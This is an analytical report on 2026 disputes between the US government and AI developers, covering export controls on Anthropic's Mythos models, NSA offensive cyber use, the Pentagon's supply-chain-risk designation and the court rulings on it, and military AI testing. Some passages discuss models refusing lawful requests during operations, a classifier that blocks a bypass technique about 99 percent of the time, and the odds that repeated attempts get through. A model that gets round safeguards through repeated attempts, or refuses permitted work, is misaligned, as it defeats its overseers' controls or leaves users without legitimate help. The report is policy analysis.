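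The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. If people abroad can reproduce much of a model's ability from its answers, the difference between using the model and receiving it is less clear. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports explicitly exclude finished programs. By analogy, the possibility of slow and costly extraction should not make every answer an export.

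This argument is persuasive for foreigners in the United States. It is less complete for users abroad, because there the letter also relied on the ordinary meaning of "export", which is sending the model out of the country. One customer sued on June 23. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so the question may remain undecided.

In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, and whether the department had skipped a consultation that the emerging-technology law requires. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. The NSA's loss of access suggests that a review could have been useful, because the Defense Department could have warned that its own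 analysts depended on the model.

### What the government got in return

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the intervening work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. It is unclear whether the NSA was in the first group to regain Mythos 5.

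Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of working, someone who tried 100 times would still have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker, and it monitors for repeated attempts.

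The company also promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to assign staff to work with the evaluators, and to set aside computing power for government research. Much of this extended work that was already under way. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick kept the right to impose them again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, but he gave no criteria for doing so. Kessler told Congress that other developers that do not follow the voluntary path in the June 2 order now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

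The dispute began over public access to a model and ended with the government getting more access before release, though officials may not have planned this. A developer watching this could reasonably conclude that showing its next model to the government early is better than losing the model for 18 days.

Anthropic wants Congress to let the government block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent and based on technical facts. It objected to action based on a secret letter that gave no details, and the record mostly supports that objection. But the government can point out that a dangerous model spreads during a hearing, so any fair process would also need a way to act within hours.

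### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's recent models followed a similar course, but the government was involved earlier. For GPT-5.6, officials rather than OpenAI first proposed the limited release, which DW describes as open only to vetted partners.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk and released it in stages, starting with vetted users. A "Critical" rating is a warning to the public, but it also gives agencies that break into computers a reason to want the model.

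The clearest record of government access to Astra is from Britain, where UK AISI tested the model before its public release. OpenAI also planned tests with US government agencies. No public report comparable to the Financial Times story about Mythos describes an intelligence agency using Astra in its operations, though the NSA's use of Mythos became public only through anonymous sources.

OpenAI later shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It is unclear whether any agency worked with it. Operators need to trust a tool to stay on its target, so an agency would have more reason to want a model shelved for being too capable than one shelved for behaving unpredictably, though testers would want to see both kinds.

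### Why developers let agencies in

The public reason for limiting access is that defenders need a head start. Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious flaws before the public had a model of this class, which supports this reason well. The case is weaker for the government's access, because the NSA had Mythos while CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, did not.

Developers can also argue that a government can't regulate or defend against something its staff have never used. The NSA's red-team exercise is the best example. Even if Warner misunderstood what he had heard, the agency used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own networks, and it is much better for its own staff to find them than for a foreign intelligence service to do so. Officials who have watched a model do this will probably also write better rules for it.

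Anthropic also had a less noble but understandable motive for giving the NSA access, which was to win goodwill. In April the company was fighting the Pentagon in court, and a useful tool at the NSA gave some officials a reason to want the fight to end. Axios reported that part of the administration did want it to end. The goodwill did not protect Anthropic from a shutdown with 90 minutes' notice two months later. It may have helped the company negotiate an end to the shutdown, but that is harder to judge from outside.

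Anthropic also has a financial incentive to give the NSA access. The amount the NSA pays, if any, is not public, and Anthropic was giving partners a great deal of free use. The larger benefit is probably indirect, since a bank that hears the NSA relies on a model may be more willing to buy from the company that made it.

### How defense turns into attack

Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the finder wants to repair it or use it. A tester who suspects that a mail server has a weakness often writes code to prove it, and that code is most of what an attacker needs. The difference comes afterwards, when a defender tells the server's maker about the flaw instead of keeping it secret as an attacker would. The sequence that TechRepublic describes, from the NSA's own systems to Microsoft's and then to offensive use, required no new model or skill at any step.

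An agency that keeps a flaw is betting that nobody else will find it soon. The odds depend on how hard others are looking. If the chance that someone else finds the flaw in a given month stays constant, it adds up like this:

| Chance that others find the flaw in a month | Within 3 months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 5% | 14% | 46% |
| 20% | 49% | 93% |

The monthly figures are invented, but a model like Mythos should raise the true figure, because everyone who has it can search the same software in the same way. Microsoft is a Glasswing partner. If the NSA used Mythos to find a flaw in a Microsoft product, Microsoft could quite possibly use Mythos to find and fix it too.

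This makes hoarding flaws less attractive to the NSA, because they stay secret for less time. It also makes hoarding more harmful to everyone else once rivals have similar models, because a foreign service may find an unpatched flaw before the manufacturer does. The agency has less reason to hoard when more defenders have the model. The White House's objection to giving 70 more companies access would have kept the number of defenders down, though its reported reasons had nothing to do with preserving secret flaws.

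There is no public evidence that the NSA has kept secret a flaw it found with Mythos, and outsiders have no way to check. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* relays the reported rationale for the offensive work, that America's adversaries will certainly be using such tools. That is a fair reason for an intelligence agency to study attacks, but it justifies keeping a particular flaw secret only if the intelligence is worth more than the damage others could do with it in the meantime. The reported rationale includes no such comparison.

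### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some officials have accused AI developers of using fear as a tactic, and some programmers share that suspicion. InfoQ (2026) describes a discussion in which commenters asked whether the alarm over Mythos was hype and recalled that OpenAI had announced an older model, GPT-2, and then held it back over safety concerns.

The timing gives the skeptics some support. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic went from believing no existing safeguards were good enough to releasing a public version in nine weeks. Anthropic may also have given up less than it appeared to by holding the model back. If officials were right that it was short of computing power, it could not have served everyone in April. Mythos Preview also cost two and a half times as much per word as the models that replaced it.

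But Anthropic could explain what had changed. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards, and it accepted that these safeguards would annoy customers by refusing some harmless requests. Mythos Preview's hacking ability was also real. UK AISI, which does not sell Anthropic's models, had independently watched it take over a simulated company network.

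The officials' own conduct is perhaps the best evidence against the charge. If they had believed the warnings were empty, they would have had no reason to seek the model for federal agencies, worry about sharing it with 70 companies or bar foreigners from using it. A warning can be accurate and also help the business of the company that issues it. In June, Anthropic's warnings hurt its business, because the government had accepted its account of Mythos and the company then had to persuade officials that the public version was safe.

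## Contracts, blacklisting and rival suppliers

In a January 2026 Department of War memo, Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that speed wins and gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to add "any lawful use" language to every contract through which the department buys AI services. This language lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it.

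The clause lets an officer try a new use of the model with approval from the department's lawyers alone, even if the developer's usage policy would otherwise forbid it. A court could in theory overrule the lawyers, but outsiders rarely learn of a classified use in time to sue. Illegal uses remain illegal, and the clause doesn't change the model itself, so a model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents will still refuse them after the developer signs.

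Hegseth also told program managers to build AI systems from parts they can swap quickly, with enough documentation for another company to connect its own model without the main contractor's help. This is sensible engineering, since models go out of date within months, but it also makes it easier to drop a developer that refuses a request.

### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

Anthropic refused. Judge Rita Lin described the events in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts.

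American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work with a looser usage policy. By January 2026 that policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. The Pentagon raised no security concern about these limits at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

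The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael emailed each other draft contract language from December to March. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

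On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei in person. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that he had other vendors who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

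The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept and prioritize orders needed for national defense. It is unclear whether the law could also force a developer to give up its contract terms, let alone retrain a model that refuses a request, and Hegseth never tested this.

Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because one implies that Anthropic is essential to national security and the other implies that it is a danger. They are partly compatible, since a government can depend on a company it distrusts, and that is when compulsion makes the most sense. But a government in that position would want to secure the company's products, and Hegseth chose to ban Anthropic's.

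Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his statement would bar a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

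On March 2, Michael completed a four-page memo justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations the next day. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Civilian agencies had started to comply on the evening of the president's order or soon after. The Treasury, the State Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among those that cut off Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. For a developer of this size, losing customers that hold Pentagon contracts is a much greater threat than losing its own contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon contract.

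### The case for the government

In a democracy, voters choose the people who decide how the country uses force, and those people answer to courts and Congress. Amodei was not elected, and if his company can forbid a lawful military use because it disagrees with the law, so can a company with the opposite politics. The armed forces would then have to follow whatever rules their software suppliers preferred at the time. People who like Anthropic's two limits might feel differently about a developer that refused to let its model help defend a particular ally.

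The government also worries about how Anthropic's limits would work during an operation. Michael told the court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a captain with fifty drones approaching the ship cannot wait for someone in San Francisco to answer, and may not be sure whether the ban covers an automated defense.

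Michael extends the argument to contractors in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news story. He told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms of service rule out weapons development and battlefield management, and that weapons developers are exactly who is in the Pentagon's supply chain. This would be a good reason to keep Claude out of weapons programs, but it is hard to reconcile with the court record, in which Anthropic had offered to drop everything except the two limits. Michael may have been thinking of the company's ordinary commercial terms.

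### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's argument about weapons is mainly about engineering. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic has seen Claude fail in ways that a customer has not, so its warning deserves some weight. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei also accepts that the military makes operational decisions and says his exceptions concern only "high-level usage areas".

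The argument about surveillance is different, because there the concern is that Claude might work too well. Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible in ways that existing law "was not written to address". For example, the law might let an agency look at one person's public posts, one photograph of a street and one purchased list of phone locations. Lawmakers could tolerate this partly because no agency had enough staff to combine such records for everybody. A model could do it for millions of people, and every step might still be lawful. "Any lawful use" is therefore a weak protection where lawmakers assumed that the work would be too tedious to do. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

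These arguments call for different remedies. If the objection to autonomous weapons is unreliability, some test result should satisfy it, and the parties could write that test into the contract. Better test results would not resolve the objection to surveillance, which only new legislation or a lasting contractual limit could meet. The government's strongest reply is that Congress should decide when the law needs updating. Anthropic can answer that it was not preventing Congress from doing so, and that a company may decline to sell something in the meantime.

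Both sides accepted that last point. Hegseth said he had other vendors, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch. They could have parted in February without either side giving up its principle, and the Pentagon would have lost only the use of Claude. But the designation also affected Anthropic's dealings with other companies, and the courts had to judge that wider effect.

### Two laws and two courts

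Hegseth used two laws. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from a 2010 effort to protect military computer systems from tampering. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. He must first consult his officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and gives agencies a similar power over contractors and subcontractors.

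*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges to FASCSA exclusions go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the older law's designation, the president's order and Hegseth's wider ban before Lin in San Francisco. Both cases began on March 9. Lin blocked the measures before her on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the FASCSA designation on April 8. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict.

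| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Must the supplier have bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Struck down | Upheld, 2 to 1 |

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the company did not fit the older law's definition of a supply chain risk, that Hegseth had not followed the required steps, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the punishment began. She also found that the law did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

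Much of her decision depended on what Anthropic could do to Claude once it was running on a military network. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model, or see what officers type into it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

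For the free speech claim, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial motive for the measures and, if so, whether the government would have taken them anyway. Michael's memo hurt the government's case because he had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public, even though the two limits had been in place for about two years. Government lawyers replied that the department would not have kept negotiating if speech were the issue. Lin thought it more likely that officials were willing to make a deal once they had made an example of the company.

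The D.C. Circuit asked whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and deferred to him on national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the older law or her finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The majority held that FASCSA doesn't require a bad motive. FASCSA also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority took to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A company that trains a model controls it in that sense, whatever its intentions.

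Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model could shut down and make an important operation fail. The evidence for this was thin. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's supposed statement that a military operation would violate its terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had given much less weight to what appear to be the same episodes. The first involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the second, an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The record doesn't show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei had told the Pentagon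 before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

Even so, Katsas described a real danger. A model can refuse a lawful request at a bad moment, and the developer's training choices affect how often that happens. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim about manipulating Claude Gov after deployment, but that the majority found Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates sufficient. The Pentagon's own testing is the main protection against a bad replacement model, so the danger grows if the department rushes its tests. But the danger applies to every developer, since OpenAI's and Google's models also refuse some requests, and an "any lawful use" clause does nothing to reduce it.

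Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA requires the same malicious intent as the older law and that Hegseth had therefore used it unlawfully. Her reading better fits the purpose of a law against sabotage, while the majority's better accounts for the possibility that a system fails in combat without anyone intending it.

On free speech, the two courts disagreed about both the law and Hegseth's motive. The February ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, since Hegseth threatened the designation specifically if Anthropic refused the clause. Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's. Lin also had to judge the president's post and the ban on all commercial activity, which look much more like punishment than the narrower exclusion before the D.C. Circuit. The refusal and the publicity probably both influenced officials. If so, a court has to guess what they would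 have done to a company that refused quietly.

### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon has a valid designation, which is enough to keep Claude out of its supply chain. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties. The ruling also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

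Contractors are less sure what they may do, and cautious ones will drop Claude without waiting to find out. Steptoe noted that by mid-October the department had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. The department had also suggested that contractors could not use Anthropic's products on certain systems even for work outside their government contracts, a restriction that may go beyond what FASCSA allows.

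On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The complaint has some merit, because nearly every software company arranges or controls its own product. Under the majority's reading, the government's power would have few limits beyond the requirements that the secretary's fears be reasonable and that he follow the law's procedure. Anthropic says the majority excused procedural shortcuts as harmless.

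Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations backed the request. They point out that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he signed the formal determination, and call this "conclusion first and justification later" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A think tank aligned with Trump sided with the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On November 18 the government urged the court to reject the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

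In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The two appeals courts could still rule differently on the same dispute.

There was little sign of a settlement in the autumn. In September, Curi (2026) wrote in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was not entirely aligned on Anthropic. On November 20, the day after Anthropic went public at a value of almost $2 trillion, Michael said the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. That value suggests the designation has not crippled Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence of what the original measures would have done, because Lin had blocked the harshest of them within a month.

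### Why one refusal rarely stops the government

Suppose four developers can each supply a suitable model, and each has a 50 percent chance of accepting the government's terms, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is (1/2)^4, or about 6 percent, so the government has about a 94 percent chance of getting a model from at least one of them.

A single developer's refusal leaves the government without a supplier only if the other three also refuse.

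| Chance that each developer accepts | Chance that at least one of four accepts | Chance that the other three all refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 51% |
| 50% | 94% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 0.8% |

In the middle row, a developer that refuses bears all the consequences of refusing but has only a one-in-eight chance of preventing anything. A manager who dislikes the terms can reasonably conclude that the government will get a model anyway, perhaps from a less careful company. If the other three managers reason the same way, all four will sign terms that none of them wanted.

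Punishing one developer makes a refusal by any of the others less likely to matter. As an invented example, if the designation of Anthropic raised each other developer's chance of accepting from 50 to 80 percent, the chance that a refusal would matter would fall from one in eight to less than one in a hundred. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and the former officials warned that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

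Developers could recover some bargaining power by acting together. Suppose there is an even chance that all four follow a common standard, under which they are equally likely to all accept or all refuse the government's terms, and that otherwise each decides separately as before. The chance that the government finds a supplier then falls from 94 to 72 percent. Competition law may limit what companies can agree among themselves, so a standard set by Congress or the Pentagon would be legally safer.

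The arithmetic leaves out some effects of refusing. A developer that refuses may keep employees who would otherwise have left, and its refusal may help its rivals get better terms than they would have asked for. Refusing also starts a public argument, which in this case reached two courts.

### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. These limits relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change, and critics asked what they added. Amodei called the technical protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic staff that later leaked.

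A few days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract to say that the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it buys commercially. This is an improvement, because purchased data is one of the areas where the law is most permissive. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, and Anthropic had also worried about a model collecting more on Americans than its user intended.

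Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses of its models before Anthropic's deadline, without a public fight. In April Google reportedly agreed to language saying its models were not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gave up any right to veto lawful decisions. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to put companies' models and other technology on its classified networks for lawful operational use. The suppliers included OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, but not Anthropic.

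The OpenAI and Google terms sound closer to Anthropic's than the bitterness of the dispute would suggest. They differ mostly in what happens when the developer and the department disagree. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would hold even if the department's lawyers considered the use legal. A statement of what a model is "meant for" lets the department decide whether a use is acceptable. Neither kind of term constrains the department much if the developer can't see how it uses the model. Developers usually can't see this on a classified network, so even Anthropic's prohibitions relied on the department to keep its word.

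Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the measures against Anthropic would chill professional debate about the risks of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities, although their employers were competing for the same work. Staff can put pressure on a developer because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily find another job. So far they have had more visible influence on the debate than on the contracts, since OpenAI and Google both signed.

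### When a developer has something nobody else has

A developer regains its leverage when the government can't get the same thing elsewhere. In the example above, if there were only one supplier, its refusal would always succeed. Anthropic came close to this position in April with Mythos Preview, which the NSA was reportedly using within weeks despite the designation. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this collaboration as evidence that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur.

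However, Mythos did not restore the Pentagon contract or get the designation lifted. The government dealt with Mythos separately and kept the ban in place. This kind of leverage also fades quickly. OpenAI had a model with comparable cyber ability by the summer, and each new rival makes it more likely that the government will find a supplier that agrees to its demands.

A developer whose model has no substitute is also more exposed to compulsion. A government with four suppliers doesn't need the Defense Production Act because it can take its business elsewhere, but it has a much better argument for using the Act if there is only one supplier. The lack of alternatives therefore strengthens the developer's bargaining position while making officials more tempted to compel it rather than negotiate.

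Even after handing over a copy of its model, a developer that is unhappy with how the Pentagon treats it can fulfill its contract and decline to offer the next version. This gives the developer a less obvious form of leverage, because the copy doesn't change and slowly falls behind newer models, and Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their release.

### The supplier clauses of NSPM-11

On June 5 Trump made part of the Pentagon's position general policy in NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI for the national security agencies. It has clauses on terminating supplier contracts and on preventing companies from disabling systems the government relies on.

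Terminating a contract is much milder than designating a company a supply chain risk. It ends the agency's own purchases but doesn't restrict which software a shipbuilder can use. It is also easier to defend legally, since even Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to pick a different vendor. If officials had done only this in February, Anthropic would have lost a contract worth up to $200 million, and other developers would have learned that refusing the clause meant losing the government's business but not their other customers'.

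The bar on disabling a system addresses a fair concern, since no army should depend on software that a company can switch off during a battle. The bar changes little for a copy inside a classified network, because Anthropic gave evidence that it has no way to switch such a copy off. It matters more for models that agencies reach through a developer's own servers.

But a developer may also need to switch off a model after finding a dangerous fault in it. If the developer can no longer do this, someone in the agency needs the power to do it and needs to hear about the fault quickly. Another part of the government can also force a shutdown. Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 this way a week after Trump signed NSPM-11.

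Neither clause covers a model that refuses an order because of how its developer trained it, which is closer to the failure Katsas feared. The Pentagon can forbid a company to interfere, but to find out whether a model will refuse orders, it has to test the model on realistic tasks before a commander's plan depends on it.

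## How fast the military puts new models into use

Before an officer can use a new model, the Pentagon has to approve it for a network, test it, connect it to military data and train people to use it. In the January 2026 Department of War memo, Hegseth made deployment within 30 days of public release "a primary procurement criterion", so a developer that wants two extra months to test a military version is at a disadvantage when the department chooses a supplier.

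Counting from public release gives the military some protection, because by the thirtieth day millions of people may have tried the model and some of its faults will be widely known. But few of those people will have asked it to plan a convoy or read a radar log. The rule also sets no timetable for models that were never publicly released, such as Mythos Preview.

### From release to a user's desk

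Software can run on a military network only after an official formally accepts its security risks by signing an "authority to operate". Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that getting this approval routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. He adds that Army approval for an office network doesn't carry over to equipment in the field, which needs a separate assessment.

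These figures support Hegseth's complaint about slowness. If a developer releases a model every two months and approval takes six months, three newer models are out by the time the military gets the one it asked for.

Hegseth's main remedy was to have offices accept one another's approvals. A monthly board can waive non-statutory requirements, but Courtney objects that it deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise, and doesn't create a standing route to approval. Monthly meetings are also slow by the memo's standard, because a problem waits 15 days on average for the next one, half of the 30 days allowed.

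The services also duplicate each other's testing and evaluation. Testers increasingly write an "assurance case", an argument backed by test results that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use, but each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force approves a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy's testers don't even have to read the results before evaluating it for ship turbines. A common standard would save months without removing any useful tests, but oddly, the memo doesn't require one.

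The board could also remove useful tests. A department manual requires the government to test AI systems on data that the contractor did not use in training, because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. The board could presumably waive this rule, since it is department policy rather than statute. It could not waive the requirements in the defense authorization act of December 2025, which requires a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days and a team, due by June 2026, to write standards for model performance and testing.

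Hegseth said in his January speech in Texas that barriers in testing and in authority to operate "are now treated as operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. An official who asks for another month of tests now has to justify the delay. This is reasonable, provided that officials who want to skip the extra tests also have to justify that choice.

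Integrating a new model depends mostly on access to data. The memo gave offices seven days to justify refusing a data request from the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, and directed the services to publish catalogs of their data. Frequent updates also create work that the memo hardly mentions. Instructions that worked well with one model can fail with its successor, so staff who get a new model every month or two have to keep rechecking tasks they thought were finished.

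Hegseth wrote much more about hiring specialists than about training ordinary users. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026) that service members need to recognize when they should not hand a decision to a machine. They are unlikely to learn this just by using a chatbot.

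The memo's measures of success reward speed and use. The CDAO reports every month on how quickly the main projects deploy AI, and ranks a wider group of projects by "speed and impact". Tools keep their funding based on how much they are used and their effect on the mission, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Effect on the mission is the right thing to measure, but it is much harder to measure than usage, which can be tracked by counting logins.

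### Fewer people to check the results

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether the military services have tested major weapons properly, and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he said the change would save $300 million a year and that redundant work was slowing the fielding of the best systems. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a USNI News report that DOT&E's budget would fall by 80 percent.

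The services still run their own tests, and former officials told Defense One that the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, was more worried. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, that the department needs someone outside a program to say whether it tested correctly, because the people who built the system may not say.

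The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the cuts a year later. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), sent to Congress on June 30, GAO reported that DOT&E had lost many of the civilians who assess individual programs and had less capacity to oversee the 173 weapon systems on its list. The office previously had about one staff member for every two of those systems, and Hegseth's order allows one for every four. The reorganization also gave the office a technical director and a team for space and strategic warfare.

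The cuts to DOT&E matter for frontier models mainly when a model becomes part of a weapon or a command system, because the office would never have reviewed a chatbot that fills in travel forms. DOT&E also wrote the manual on testing AI, including the rule about independent data, so the cuts roughly halved the staff of the office best placed to explain why the rule exists.

A smaller group inside the CDAO, the Responsible AI Division, is supposed to help programs across the department use AI safely. Military Times reported that the division had filled 3 of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, and that officials told auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. That lapse came before Hegseth's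 memo, so his push for speed did not cause it. The Pentagon has agreed to address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 report behind these figures, counts 378 AI uses across the department. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in operational use. That result is hard to interpret, since careful teams find risks. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Those answers are a clearer warning, though some of the projects were at an early stage and ten out of 378 is a small sample.

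The department has kept some checks on AI-generated code. Under rules that took effect on September 8, code written by AI is treated as unverified until someone reviews it, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### GenAI.mil and the 30-day rule

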